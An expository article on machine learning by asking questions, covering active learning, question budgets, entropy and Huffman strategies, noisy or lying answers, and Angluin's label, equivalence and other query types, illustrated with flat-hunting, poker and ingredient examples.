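# Learning by asking people questions: question types, question limits and the cost of answering

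## What it means to learn by asking

Learning by asking is a form of machine learning in which a program chooses questions to ask a person and uses the answers to work out a rule or preference the person has in mind. A mail filter learns this way when it shows its user a doubtful message and asks whether it is spam. A coding agent does the same on a smaller scale when it asks which version of a library to write for.

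The program is the *learner* and the person who answers is the *teacher*. In theorems, the teacher is usually an idealised source of answers, an "oracle", which never tires and, unless the theorem allows for noise, never errs. The learner starts with a *hypothesis space*, the set of rules or preferences that it considers possible. An answer that contradicts a hypothesis removes it from the set. Learning ends when one hypothesis remains, or when the remaining ones are so alike that the choice between them doesn't matter. If the person's actual rule is not in the hypothesis space, no series of questions will lead the learner to it.

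Angluin's *Queries and Concept Learning* (1988) gave the subject much of its formal vocabulary and illustrated it with poker. The learner has to work out the rule for which of two hands beats the other. Each case is a pair of hands, and the hypothesis space contains every rule the learner's description language can express. The learner might show the teacher a hand with two twos and a hand with two jacks and ask whether the first beats the second, and the teacher would answer no. A question that asks for the classification of one particular case is a *label question*, which theorists call a membership query.

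Most machine learning is *passive learning*, in which cases arrive at random with their correct labels and the learner fits a rule to them without asking questions. In *active learning*, the cases arrive without labels and the learner decides which labels to ask for, usually choosing each question based on the answers so far (*adaptive questioning*). *Interactive Machine Learning* (Zhu, 2023) gives both the same aim. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner should end up with a rule whose error (the probability that it misclassifies a new case) is at most ε above that of the best rule in the hypothesis space. A passive learner needs a label for every case that arrives, whereas an active learner needs only the labels it requests.

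### A cut-off among 1,000 cases

Suppose a person looking for a flat has a list of 1,000, ordered by rent. They would take any flat up to a certain rent and none above it. The learner does not know the cut-off. It may fall after any of the 1,000 flats, or before the first, so the hypothesis space has 1,001 members.

Suppose the person would take flats 1 to 617. The learner asks about flat 500 and hears yes, which rules out every cut-off below 500. It then asks about flats 750 (no), 625 (no), 562 (yes), 593 (yes), 609 (yes), 617 (yes), 621 (no), 619 (no) and 618 (no). After these ten questions, only one hypothesis remains. Ten questions are enough wherever the cut-off lies, because each one splits the remaining hypotheses as evenly as possible, reducing the original 1,001 to at most 501, then 251, 126, 63, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1.

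If the learner instead receives the person's verdicts on ten flats chosen at random, it knows the most expensive flat the person accepted and the cheapest they refused, but not their verdict on any flat between those two. On average, that leaves about 180 flats undecided. With 100 random verdicts, it leaves about 18. To be sure of the cut-off, the learner needs the verdicts on both flat 617 and flat 618, and it must see 708 of the 1,000 flats to have an even chance of having drawn both.

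Much of the saving comes from skipping questions whose answers the learner can infer, which doesn't require choosing questions cleverly. If the person accepted flat 400, for example, the learner doesn't need to ask about flat 350. If the flats again arrive in random order without verdicts, and the learner asks only when it cannot infer the verdict, it gets through the whole list with 13 or 14 questions on average, only three or four more than the ten that halving takes. Dasgupta's *Two faces of active learning* calls such learners "mellow" because they query any case on which the surviving hypotheses disagree, without looking for the most informative one.

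The contrast extends from the list to an endless supply of cases if the learner is allowed a small error ε. A passive learner needs about 1/ε random labelled cases to find a cut-off that accurately. An active learner can gather about 1/ε unlabelled cases, put them in order, and find the change-over by halving, which takes about log₂(1/ε) label questions. Dasgupta calculates that active learning needs about 20 labels where passive learning needs a million. *Activized Learning* (2011) shows that, for cut-offs, log₂(m) + 1 label requests achieve what any given passive method achieves with m labelled examples. Active learning reduces only the number of labels, so the learner still needs the million cases.

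Not every problem allows this gain. A person might distrust cheap flats as well as expensive ones, and accept only a band of ten consecutive flats on the list. Until the learner asks about a flat in the band, every answer is no and rules out very little. Asking about every tenth flat can take nearly 100 questions to locate the band, after which halving finds its edges in a few more. Dasgupta proved in *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning* that for narrow enough intervals, some targets require on the order of 1/ε labels whatever strategy the learner follows. Zhu, summarising the later literature, says that exponential savings appear mostly when the hypothesis space is fairly simple and the answers contain little noise.

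A learner that chooses its own cases also runs a risk that passive learning avoids, because the chosen cases do not represent the cases to come. Dasgupta describes a learner that always asks about the case nearest to its current cut-off. In his example, 90% of the cases lie in two large groups at the ends of a line, with two small groups between them. The first random labels probably all come from the large groups, so the learner places its cut-off inside one of the small groups and then asks only about cases there. It never checks the other small group, which it has misclassified entirely. It settles on a cut-off with 5% error although another has 2.5%, and even infinitely many labels would not correct it. A learner can avoid this by keeping every hypothesis that the answers leave plausible, instead of a single best guess, and asking wherever those hypotheses disagree.

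### A rule, a preference, a single request

The poker rule has a right answer that does not depend on who gives it, and so does the question of whether a molecule binds to a given target. For rules like these, the learner can ask any competent teacher, divide the questions among thousands of them, and measure its error on cases it has not seen. The builders of ImageNet, a collection of about 15 million labelled images, divided the work this way. Zhu reports that the labelling took 48,940 annotators in 167 countries and more than two years.

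When a learner asks about a preference, such as which flat a person would rather live in, only that person can answer, and nobody else can correct a mistake. But the learner often needs to know much less, because it only has to find the best choice and can stop asking once no further answer would change it. *Preference Elicitation and Query Learning* (Blum, Jackson and colleagues, 2004) compares preference elicitation with query learning, using auctions in which bidders want bundles of items. With n items there are 2ⁿ − 1 bundles that a bidder might value, which soon becomes too many to ask about as n grows. But suppose one bidder is a collector who would pay $100 for the full set and at most $50 for anything less, while the other bidder would pay at most $50 even for the full set. The auctioneer can then give everything to the collector without learning exactly what either bidder would pay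 for each smaller bundle.

Choo, Goldberg and Teh (2026), in *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries*, extend the same idea to several people, each with their own minimum standards. Their learner proposes lotteries, meaning random mixtures of m options, and each person replies only "accept" or "reject". Learning one person's standards completely takes on the order of m·log(1/ε) questions, where ε is the numerical precision, because the learner in effect repeats the search for a cut-off on one pair of options after another. But it only has to find one lottery that everyone accepts, or establish that none exists, so it works out a person's standards only when that person rejects the current proposal.

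Rules and preferences sometimes overlap. Viappiani studied users whose preferences depend on features they define themselves, such as a buyer who wants a "safe" car and has their own idea of what "safe" means. The learner must then learn a concept, as in the poker example, but only well enough to make a good decision.

Clarifying a single request is a third, more modest problem. The person has said what they want but left something out. The learner needs the missing detail only for this task, and can ask for it, guess, or search elsewhere. At most a few questions are worth the interruption, since there may be no later task that benefits from the answers. The missing detail can still matter a great deal. In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) rewrote software bug reports to leave out some of the details. On 700 tasks, their coding agent succeeded 43.8% of the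 time with the full reports and 23.7% with the incomplete ones.

### Why the choice of questions matters for AI

Developers commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. A second model learns to predict their choices, and its predictions then serve as the reward in training. Human choices are scarce, especially where each one takes an expert's careful judgement, as in the medical applications that *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) gives as an example. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) therefore treats collecting answers as a problem of experimental design, which involves deciding which comparisons to ask for and from which people.

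Careful question design can reduce the number of questions a learner needs to ask. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, describes a method that used fewer than 20,000 choices between responses to match a standard method that used 200,000. A language model wrote sixteen responses to each prompt. An ensemble of 100 small networks then predicted which response in each pair a person would prefer, and the learner asked about the pair on which the predictions varied most. For a prompt about the sentiment of a sentence, a choice between "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." would reveal almost nothing, while a choice between "positive" and "Neutral." would be useful.

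Part of that tenfold gain came from updating the model continuously as choices arrived, rather than from the selection of questions. A reward model trained on real human feedback made the choices in place of people. The team's much larger figure, a thousandfold saving at a million choices, is an extrapolation from the measured curves.

Besides scarcity, another reason to choose questions well is that people often cannot write down what they want in advance. *Learning Modulo Theories for preference elicitation in hybrid domains* (2015) notes that users usually cannot define their preferences before they have seen some tentative results, and that a complete specification would take more time and effort than they can spare. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports the same difficulty among three junior researchers who used a research agent, a program that searches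 the literature and writes a report with citations. The study compared 203 first requests with their final rewordings. In 176 pairs, the final version added information, most often the scope of the question (such as a period or a population), then precise technical terms, then the kind of answer wanted.

Asking would be the obvious response to such gaps, and the agents seldom did it. Wen and colleagues removed details of these kinds from benchmark questions and gave both versions to three research agents. Most often the agents answered without any sign that something was missing. When they did register a gap, they usually stated an assumption and went on. The citations stayed as accurate as before, but the reports served the original need less well. Stating an assumption did not reliably help either: in three of four conditions those runs lost more quality than the runs in which the agent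 had registered nothing. (The agents may have registered only the worst gaps, which would account for some of this.)

Instructing a model to ask for clarification does not seem to be enough. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) found that prompted models either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. They conclude that a model has to learn both when and how to ask. Some agents in everyday use do stop to ask on their own. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code pauses to ask on complex tasks more often than its users interrupt it, according to a study by the company covered in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*.

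How much a learner can get out of a person depends partly on the form of the question and the form of the answer. A question may concern a single case, a comparison of cases, or a property in general, and which form is easiest depends on the subject. Angluin points out that a program may struggle to construct a simulated X-ray with exactly the features it wants to ask about, and that asking about a whole class of X-rays avoids this difficulty. A learner gets less from a bare "no" than from a "no" with a case on which its proposed rule fails. A person who answers in their own words may also mention something the learner had never thought to ask about.

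Answering also takes time, effort and knowledge. In two examples from Vijayvargiya and colleagues, someone who reports a bug can read out the web address in an error message but probably cannot describe the internal state of a cache. The learner also has a *question budget*, the number of questions it is allowed to ask. A larger budget does not always produce a better result. In the same team's experiments, success often levelled off or fell as the agent asked more, because the extra answers included material that was irrelevant or that the agent could not use.

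## How much a yes/no answer can tell

Ten questions were enough to find the flat-hunter's cut-off among 1,001 possibilities, and no smaller number could guarantee finding it. In any strategy, the answers so far determine the next question. Two hypotheses that produce the same series of answers therefore lead to the same questions, so the learner cannot tell them apart. Since k yes/no answers can form only 2ᵏ different series, they separate at most 2ᵏ hypotheses. Nine answers separate at most 512 and ten at most 1,024. Twenty separate at most 1,048,576. Gill and Wu (2010), in *Twenty Questions Games Always End With Yes*, trace the name of the parlour game to this number, which should cover any object a player is likely to think of.

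If each question has d possible answers, the bound becomes dᵏ. A rating from one to five carries at most log₂ 5, or 2.32, bits, so five ratings could in principle separate 1,001 hypotheses. Whether they do depends on how the person uses the scale. If the flat-hunter gives a five to every flat within the limit and a one to every other, the ratings tell the learner no more than yes and no did. (A "no" that comes with a counterexample can take as many forms as there are cases, so this bound restricts it much less.)

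### Likely and unlikely hypotheses

Counting treats all hypotheses alike, but a learner often has reason to think some likelier than others. Suppose a person wants a document in one of four formats. From earlier requests, the learner gives PDF a probability of 0.4, Word 0.3, a web page 0.2 and plain text 0.1. *Entropy* measures how uncertain the learner is. It is the sum, over all hypotheses, of p × log₂(1/p), where p is the probability of the hypothesis. Here

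H = 0.4 × 1.32 + 0.3 × 1.74 + 0.2 × 2.32 + 0.1 × 3.32 = 1.85 bits.

Four equally likely formats would give 2 bits, the most that four hypotheses can have.

No strategy can identify the format in fewer than H questions on average, because a yes/no answer removes at most one bit of uncertainty on average and the learner has to remove all 1.85 bits. The best strategy is a *Huffman code*. To build it, the learner joins the two least likely hypotheses into a group, adds their probabilities, and repeats until only one group remains. In the example, plain text and web page form a group with probability 0.3. That group and Word are now the two least likely, so they form a group with probability 0.6, which then joins PDF. The learner asks questions that undo the joins in reverse order, starting with "PDF?", then "Word?" after a no, and "Web page?" after another no. This takes one question with probability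 0.4, two with 0.3 and three with 0.3, which makes 1.9 on average.

No strategy needs fewer questions on average than this one, because there is always a best strategy that uses its last question to separate the two least likely hypotheses. If a likelier hypothesis took the most questions to identify, swapping it with a less likely one that took fewer would lower the average. The learner can therefore treat these two as a single hypothesis and apply the same argument to the smaller problem.

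A Huffman code also needs fewer than H + 1 questions on average. This follows from a strategy that identifies each hypothesis of probability p in log₂(1/p) questions, rounded up. A strategy with a given number of questions n for each hypothesis exists whenever the values of 2⁻ⁿ add up to at most 1, a condition known as Kraft's inequality. Here each value is at most p, and the probabilities add up to 1, so the condition holds. Rounding up adds less than one question per hypothesis, so this strategy averages fewer than H + 1 questions, and the Huffman code does at least as well. The average can come close to H + 1. With two hypotheses at 99% and 1%, the entropy is only 0.08 bits, but telling them apart still takes one question.

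A careful learner might also want a yes to "Is it plain text?" before acting, instead of inferring the format from three noes. Gill and Wu studied this requirement, which the parlour game also imposes, and proved that the best average still lies between H and H + 1. But the requirement can change which strategy is best. With four equally likely formats, naming them one by one takes as many questions on average as splitting them into pairs. With any other probabilities, naming them from most to least likely takes fewer, and in the example it averages 2.0 questions, compared with 2.3 for splitting.

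*Optimal sets of questions for Twenty Questions* (Filmus and Mehalel, 2021) points out that Huffman's method also works for questions with d answers. The average number of questions then cannot fall below H / log₂ d.

### Restricted questions

A Huffman code may require any question, including "Is the last flat you would take number 3, 88, 412 or 900?" People are rarely asked such questions. On an ordered list, the answer to a label question such as "Would you take flat 500?" shows only whether the cut-off lies below a given point.

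Suppose the flat-hunter stopped at flat 617 on a previous visit. The learner is 90% sure that the cut-off hasn't moved and spreads the other 10% evenly over the remaining 1,000 possibilities, so the entropy is about 1.5 bits. With label questions alone, the learner needs two answers to confirm its guess, a yes for flat 617 and a no for flat 618, and even the best strategy takes about 2.8 questions on average. If the learner can also ask "Is 617 still your limit?", the average falls to 2.0.

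Dagan, Filmus and colleagues (2017), in *Twenty (simple) questions*, proved that these two kinds of question are enough in general. "Is x below c?" alone guarantees an average of at most H + 2 questions, and no better guarantee is possible with that kind alone. Adding "Is x equal to c?" lowers the limit to H + 1, the same guarantee that a Huffman code gives when any yes/no question is allowed. To achieve this, the questioner asks whether the most likely hypothesis is correct whenever its probability is at least 0.3, and otherwise asks the "below c?" question that divides the probability most evenly.

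Matching the Huffman code exactly, for every possible set of probabilities, requires a much larger stock of questions. Dagan and colleagues showed that the learner needs about 1.25ⁿ questions to choose from, where n is the number of hypotheses. For 100 hypotheses, that is about five billion questions, against about 200 of the two simple kinds. (The 1.25 is exact only for certain values of n, but Filmus and Mehalel showed that the base never drops below 1.236. With three possible answers per question, it rises to about 1.38.) The larger stock saves the learner less than one question on average, so few designers are likely to want it.

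The stock can shrink much further if the learner accepts a slightly longer conversation. For example, a million hypotheses can each be described by two properties with 1,000 possible values each. Asking "below c?" and "equal to c?" about one property at a time then takes a stock of about 4,000 questions and guarantees H + 2. With three properties of 100 values each, the stock falls to about 600 questions and the guarantee becomes H + 3.

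Another natural restriction is on the number of items a question may name, since few people can keep a list of 500 in mind while they answer. If the person wants exactly one of 1,024 items and each question may name only one, the learner can need 1,023 questions. By Katona's formula, quoted in *Generalising separating families of fixed size* (2015), that number falls to 105 if each question may name ten items, and to 16 if it may name 100. If a question may name half of the items, ten questions are enough, which matches the counting bound.

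### Questions fixed in advance

A printed questionnaire cannot be adaptive, because someone has to write all its questions before the first answer arrives. How much the learner loses by not adapting depends on which questions it may use. Lecomte, Ódor and Thiran (2020) describe the two extremes in *The power of adaptivity in source identification with time queries*.

If any yes/no question is allowed and the hypotheses are equally likely, a questionnaire fixed in advance needs no more questions than one that adapts to the answers. Number the hypotheses from 0 to 1,000 and write each number with ten binary digits, so that 617 becomes 1001101001. Each question asks about one digit, so ten answers identify the number. But the last question amounts to "Would you accept an odd number of flats?", which nobody could answer without counting.

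If only "below c?" questions are available, fixing them in advance takes far more questions than choosing each one based on earlier answers. Exactly one such question separates each pair of neighbouring hypotheses, so a fixed list that works in every case must include all N − 1 questions for N hypotheses. In the flats example, that means asking about each of the 1,000 flats. Halving, which is adaptive, needs only about log₂ N questions, or ten.

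Adaptive questioning has a further advantage when some hypotheses are more likely than others, even if the learner can ask any question. A fixed questionnaire that always identifies the right hypothesis needs log₂ N questions, however unequal the probabilities are. The learner that was 90% sure of flat 617 would still need ten questions with a fixed questionnaire, but would need only two on average if it could stop early.

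The gap between fixed and adaptive questions can widen when answers carry more information than yes or no. Lecomte and colleagues considered an epidemic that spreads along a line of n people, where each answer gives a noisy measure of the distance to the first case. For a given level of noise, fixed questions have to go to a constant fraction of the people, while the number of adaptive questions grows only as log log n.

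### Choosing the next question

A learner with a limited stock of questions needs a way to pick the next one. The usual measure is *information gain*, the entropy before the question minus the expected entropy after it. For a yes/no question with a truthful answer, it depends only on the probability q that the answer will be yes. It equals

h(q) = q × log₂(1/q) + (1 − q) × log₂(1/(1 − q)),

the entropy of a yes/no event with probability q. An even chance gives a full bit, a 10% chance 0.47 bits, and a 1% chance 0.08. The *greedy rule* always asks the question with the highest gain, which for yes/no questions means the one that splits the probability most evenly. If some questions cost more than others, the rule divides each gain by the cost.

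Because the greedy rule considers only the next question, it can take more questions on average than necessary. For the four document formats, it first asks whether the person wants one of PDF and plain text, an even split worth a full bit. The Huffman code's first question, "PDF?", is worth 0.97 bits. But after a yes to the greedy question, the learner has to distinguish PDF, with probability 0.4, from plain text, with probability 0.1, which gains only 0.72 bits. The greedy strategy takes 2 questions on average instead of 1.9. *Constrained Optimal Querying* (Zhang, Sun and Chen, 2022), which gives these probabilities as an example, proves that the loss stays small when the learner can ask anything, since the greedy average is always below H + 1.

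When only certain questions are available, finding the best strategy is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it quickly in every case. The greedy rule, however, is guaranteed to use on average at most ln(1/p) + 1 times as many questions as the best strategy, where p is the probability of the least likely hypothesis (Golovin, Krause and Ray, 2010, *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations*). For 1,001 equally likely hypotheses, that factor is about eight. *A Tight Analysis of Greedy Yields Subexponential Time Approximation* (Li, Liang and Mussmann, 2019) proves that for n equally likely hypotheses the factor grows no faster than log n / log log n, and that it does grow that fast for some sets of questions.

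These figures are worst cases. Zhang and colleagues tried the greedy rule on a one-player version of Battleship, in which the learner must find which of 1,850,736 arrangements of ships is on the board by firing at one square at a time. Counting the arrangements gives a minimum of 21 shots, and the greedy rule took about 1.4 times that minimum.

A cleverer rule probably couldn't do much better across the board. According to Szyfelbein (2026), in *Simpler Logarithmic Approximation Algorithms for the Optimal Decision Tree*, fast algorithms can't achieve a factor that grows more slowly than log n in most versions of the problem. Szyfelbein's method picks a batch of questions with a low total cost that would together cut the hypotheses into much smaller groups, asks them until the remaining group is small enough, and starts again. Its guarantee covers the average and the worst case at once, and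 allows for questions of unequal cost.

The greedy rule can fail badly when the learner doesn't need to know everything. Suppose a guest avoids exactly one of 100 ingredients, each equally likely, and the cook wants to know only whether the planned peanut sauce is safe. "Do you avoid peanuts?" settles it. But all 100 questions of this form have the same information gain about *which* ingredient the guest avoids, so the greedy rule may leave peanuts until last and ask about 50 questions on average. Golovin and colleagues use an example with this structure. Measuring the gain on the decision itself would fix it, but they show that this version can also cost on the order of n / log n times the optimum, because some questions are worthless alone and decisive together. (To find out whether two guests share a table, one has to ask about both.)

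They fix this by giving each pair of hypotheses that would lead to different decisions a weight equal to the product of the two probabilities. The learner then asks the question that it expects to eliminate the most weight. This restores the same kind of logarithmic guarantee. They tested a faster approximation on simulated people who chose between lotteries. The learner had to work out which of four economic theories described them. The approximation beat information gain when the details of each theory were known, but did slightly worse when they were uncertain. Information gain beat random questions in both tests, so it remains a reasonable default.

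Language models sometimes ask questions whose answers give them no new information. Grand, Pepe and colleagues (2025), in *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?*, used a two-player version of Battleship in which one player asks yes/no questions in ordinary language and the other, who sees the whole board, answers. The information gain was zero for 18.5% of Llama-4-Scout's questions and 14.6% of GPT-4o's. Both models are now old, but the paper's solution does not depend on the model. The model proposes several questions, a program works out the answer to each on many possible boards, and the player asks the question with the highest information gain. This almost eliminated questions with zero gain.

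### Wrong answers

So far every answer has been true. If the person answers wrongly with probability p, a single answer can no longer rule a hypothesis out, and its information gain becomes

h(p + (1 − 2p) × q) − h(p),

where q is again the probability that the true answer is yes. The first term is the learner's uncertainty about the answer it will hear, and the second is the part of that uncertainty that comes from errors alone. The first term is at most 1, so an answer is worth at most 1 − h(p) bits. At an error rate of 50%, it is worth nothing.

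People make enough mistakes to noticeably reduce how much an answer can tell. In Grand and colleagues' Battleship experiment, human players answered 92.5% of 931 questions correctly. At that accuracy, a yes/no answer carries at most 0.62 bits. The players could see the board, and the team had already dropped questions with disputed answers. People answering about their own preferences may well do worse, and people make more mistakes when they are tired.

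For large n, about log₂ n / (1 − h(p)) questions are both necessary and sufficient to find one of n ordered hypotheses with a vanishing risk of error, according to *Noisy Sorting Capacity* (2022). *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* (2023) gives a finer formula that includes the risk of a wrong conclusion the learner will accept. Applied to the 1,001 cut-offs, the two formulas give roughly these averages:

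| Error rate | Most bits per answer | Questions, first formula | Questions, 1% risk of a wrong conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 10 | 10 |
| 5% | 0.71 | 14 | 17 |
| 10% | 0.53 | 19 | 24 |
| 20% | 0.28 | 36 | 47 |

When some answers may be wrong, the learner does better to keep every hypothesis and adjust the probabilities than to ask each question three times and take the majority answer. At a 10% error rate, asking three times turns the ten questions about flats into 30 and still leaves a 25% chance of getting at least one of the ten wrong. To adjust the probabilities after each answer, the learner multiplies the probability of every hypothesis that agrees with the answer by 1 − p, where p is the error rate, and that of every other hypothesis by p, then rescales them to add up to 1. It then picks a question that splits the new probabilities in half. *Collaborative 20 Questions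 for Target Localization* (2013) cites a theorem of Jedynak's that this strategy leaves the lowest expected entropy after any given number of questions.

A similar result holds when a person picks a favourite from several options. *Bayes-Optimal Entropy Pursuit for Active Choice-Based Preference Learning* (2017) shows that the greedy rule is optimal for reducing entropy over a whole series of questions if the learner can make up the options freely. Each question can then remove the same amount of uncertainty, whatever came before. For ranking questions in general, however, *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings* (2021) points out that greedy choices need not come within any constant factor of the best.

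All the figures in the table assume that errors are independent, which is doubtful for people. This matters most near the end of the search, because the extra questions in the last column go mainly to the two cases on either side of the cut-off. The learner would ask about flats 617 and 618 repeatedly, and a person who misread the advertisement for flat 618 will probably give the same wrong answer each time.

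In a harsher model, the person's errors are not random, and they may lie up to k times, whenever it does the most damage. This is the *Rényi–Ulam game*. *Propositional dynamic logic for searching games with errors* (2014) notes that Ulam asked how many questions it would take to find a number up to a million if the other player may lie once or twice, and that Rényi had posed the problem earlier. With one lie, 25 questions are enough, five more than with none, according to *A simple solution to Ulam's liar game with one lie* (2007). Asking each of the original 20 questions three times would take 60.

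The saving is possible because later answers can expose a lie. Suppose the number is below 500,000 and the person denies it. The learner moves to the upper half, where the true answer to every question is "lower". A long run of identical answers is unlikely if the person is telling the truth, so the learner goes back and checks. *The entropy of lies* (Dagan, Filmus and colleagues, 2018) builds a strategy on this observation that takes roughly log₂ n + k × log₂ log₂ n questions when all numbers are equally likely.

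If the number of lies can grow with the number of questions, too high a share of lies makes learning impossible, however many questions are asked. Dagan and colleagues report that a learner can tolerate lies in up to a quarter of the answers when the questions are fixed in advance, and any share below a third when each question can depend on earlier answers. If a third of the answers were instead wrong at random, the learner could still succeed, but more slowly, gaining about 0.08 bits per answer.

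## Questions about cases and questions about whole rules

Each of the ten questions that found the flat-hunter's cut-off was about a single flat. The learner could instead have guessed the whole rule and asked the flat-hunter to confirm it, saying, "You would take flats 1 to 500 and no others." A bare "no" would have ruled out only one of the 1,001 possible cut-offs. But the flat-hunter might well have said, "No, I'd take 550 too", which would have ruled out every cut-off below 550. Flat 550 is a *counterexample*, a case on which the learner's proposal is wrong.

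Angluin distinguished six kinds of question, one of which is the label question. In the other five, the learner proposes a set of cases and asks how it relates to the set the rule covers. In the poker example, the rule covers every pair of hands in which the first beats the second.

| Question | What the learner asks | Poker example | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label (membership) | Does the rule cover this case? | Does this pair of twos beat that pair of jacks? | No |
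| Equivalence | Is the proposal exactly the rule? | Does the first hand win exactly when it has two or three cards of equal value? | No, a pair of twos loses to a pair of jacks |
| Subset | Does the rule cover everything in the proposal? | Does three of a kind always win? | No, it loses to a straight |
| Superset | Does the proposal include everything the rule covers? | Does the first hand need a pair or better to win? | No, queen high beats jack high |
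| Disjointness | Do the proposal and the rule have no case in common? | Is a flush unbeatable? | No, a full house beats it |
| Exhaustiveness | Does every case fall under the proposal, the rule or both? | Does the first hand always win unless the second has a pair or better? | No, jack high loses to queen high |

In the full form of the last five questions, the teacher gives a counterexample with each "no", as in the table. In the *restricted* form, the teacher says only yes or no. Angluin's learner has to name the rule exactly, whichever counterexamples it receives, so the bounds hold even if the teacher, who always tells the truth, chooses the least helpful counterexamples.

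A proposal can include a case that the rule does not cover, or leave out one that it does. A counterexample to an equivalence question may show either error, and *Counterexample Guided Learning in the Large using Reasoning Agents* (2026) points out that the learner can tell from it whether the proposal was too broad or too narrow. A subset question can reveal only wrongly included cases, and a superset question only missing ones.

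People have answered even the artificial-sounding questions among these in practice. Angluin describes a debugging system that Ehud Shapiro built in the early 1980s for the programming language Prolog. When a sorting program failed, the system asked the programmer whether any output would be correct for the list [2, 1]. The programmer said yes and supplied [1, 2]. This was a disjointness question, and [1, 2] was the counterexample. To locate the faulty line, the system asked label questions, such as whether 3 is a member of the list [1, 2].

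### A secret among 1,024 strings

Suppose the teacher's rule covers exactly one string of ten binary digits. There are 1,024 hypotheses, so ten yes/no questions would be enough if the learner could ask about one digit at a time. But Angluin requires every proposal to be a member of the hypothesis space, so the learner can propose only one string at a time.

A teacher who has not settled on a string can always give the least useful answer that still fits some string. If the learner asks a label question about string x, the teacher says no. If the learner proposes x in an equivalence or subset question, the teacher says no and gives x itself as the counterexample. If the learner asks whether x and the rule are disjoint, the teacher says yes. Each answer eliminates only x, so the learner may need 1,023 questions, even though it can mix all four kinds.

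A single superset question with a counterexample is enough to find the secret string. The learner proposes any string and asks whether it includes everything the rule covers. If the guess is wrong, the teacher has to name something that the rule covers and the proposal leaves out, which can only be the secret string.

If the teacher answers the same superset question with a bare "no", the learner can again eliminate only one string at a time. At the start, a bare "no" gives about 0.0014 bits of information, while a "no" that comes with the secret string gives ten. The same difference appears with the guest who avoids one of 100 ingredients. When asked "Do you avoid anything besides peanuts?", the guest rules out only peanuts by answering "yes" but identifies the ingredient by answering "yes, sesame".

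A counterexample helps only if the teacher cannot pick an uninformative one. When the learner proposes the wrong string in an equivalence question, the proposal and the rule disagree on two strings, the proposed one and the secret one. The unhelpful teacher always returns the proposed one. Braverman, Livni and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Equivalence Queries, Revisited*, point out that a teacher who picked between the two at random would reveal the secret half the time, so the learner would need about three questions on average, including the one that confirms the answer.

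Superset questions don't always help the learner either. Angluin reports a construction, from a seminar at the University of California, Santa Cruz, for which all six kinds of question fail, even with counterexamples. In a food version of it, a menu has 1,024 starters and 1,024 main courses. A guest of type 5 eats starter 5 but no other starter, and every main course except number 5. The other types follow the same pattern. All guests drink water and none drinks wine.

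Suppose the learner asks whether type 5's diet includes everything the guest eats. A guest of any other type can answer, "No, I eat main course 5", which eliminates only type 5. If the learner proposes type 5 in an equivalence or subset question, the guest can answer, "No, I don't eat starter 5", which also eliminates only type 5. The guest can give water as a counterexample to any disjointness question and wine as a counterexample to any exhaustiveness question, and neither answer eliminates any type. The learner may again need 1,023 questions.

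### Letting the surviving hypotheses vote

Equivalence questions become much more powerful if the learner may propose any set of cases. The learner can then propose the set of all cases that more than half of the remaining hypotheses cover. Any counterexample is a case that at least half of those hypotheses got wrong, so it eliminates them. With N hypotheses, this *majority vote* needs at most log₂ N equivalence questions, or at most ten for 1,024 hypotheses.

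Majority vote does even better with the secret string. Each string belongs to only one of the 1,024 hypotheses, so the majority vote excludes every string and the learner proposes the empty set. The only possible counterexample is the secret string. Maass and Turan note in *Lower Bound Methods and Separation Results for On-Line Learning Models* (1992) that allowing the learner to propose the empty set cuts the number of counterexamples it may need from n − 1 to 1, where n is the number of strings.

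The empty set is not in the hypothesis space, because the teacher always has some string in mind, so Angluin's requirement rules out the proposal that would have helped. The requirement does no harm with cut-offs, because the majority vote of the surviving cut-offs is always equivalent to a cut-off near the middle, which is in the hypothesis space. With 1,001 possible cut-offs, the learner needs at most nine counterexamples to identify the right one.

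The learner still has to choose its proposals well. Suppose it always proposes the smallest set of flats consistent with the answers so far. It first proposes no flats, and the person replies "I'd take flat 1". It then proposes flat 1 alone, the person replies "I'd take flat 2", and so on. If the cut-off is at flat 617, this can take 617 counterexamples.

One reason to accept such a restriction is that the majority may not make sense as a rule. Braverman and colleagues give the example of learning how a person ranks several options. Suppose three rankings of flats A, B and C survive: A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two of the three place A above B, two place B above C, and two place C above A. These majority preferences are circular, so nobody could confirm them as their ranking. A second reason is that keeping a list of all surviving hypotheses is impractical in most domains, as Angluin acknowledges.

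Braverman and colleagues found that the learner can propose only rules from the hypothesis space and still need few questions if the teacher is less hostile. They consider teachers who choose a counterexample by looking only at the cases on which the proposal and the correct rule disagree, ignoring which of the two includes each case. Such a teacher might pick one of these cases at random or always give the simplest. With any such teacher, the expected number of proposals is again at most proportional to log N.

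Real people may not meet this condition. A user who complains about unwanted recommendations but never mentions missing ones treats the two kinds of error differently, as did the teacher who forced the learner to ask 1,023 questions about the secret string.

### Combining labels and proposals

Angluin calls a teacher a *minimally adequate teacher* if they answer both label questions and equivalence questions, and give a counterexample when the rule proposed in an equivalence question is wrong. For several kinds of rule, combining the two kinds of question works when using either alone does not.

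Suppose a flat-hunter cares about six features: balcony, lift, garden, quiet street, parking and a nearby station. They accept a flat if it has either a balcony and a lift, or a garden and a quiet street. No feature counts against a flat. Theorists call this kind of rule a *monotone DNF formula*, a list of combinations, any one of which is enough. Angluin's algorithm can learn such a rule.

1. The learner first proposes that the person would accept no flat at all. The person objects that they would take one with a balcony, a lift, a quiet street and parking.
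2. The learner removes one feature at a time and asks whether the person would still take the flat. Without the balcony, no. Without the lift, no. Without the quiet street, yes, so the learner drops that feature for good. Without parking as well, yes again. What remains is "balcony and lift".
3. The learner proposes "balcony and lift" as the whole rule. The person objects that they would take a flat with a garden, a quiet street, a lift and a nearby station. Four more label questions reduce this to "garden and quiet street".
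4. The learner proposes "balcony and lift, or garden and quiet street", and the person says yes.

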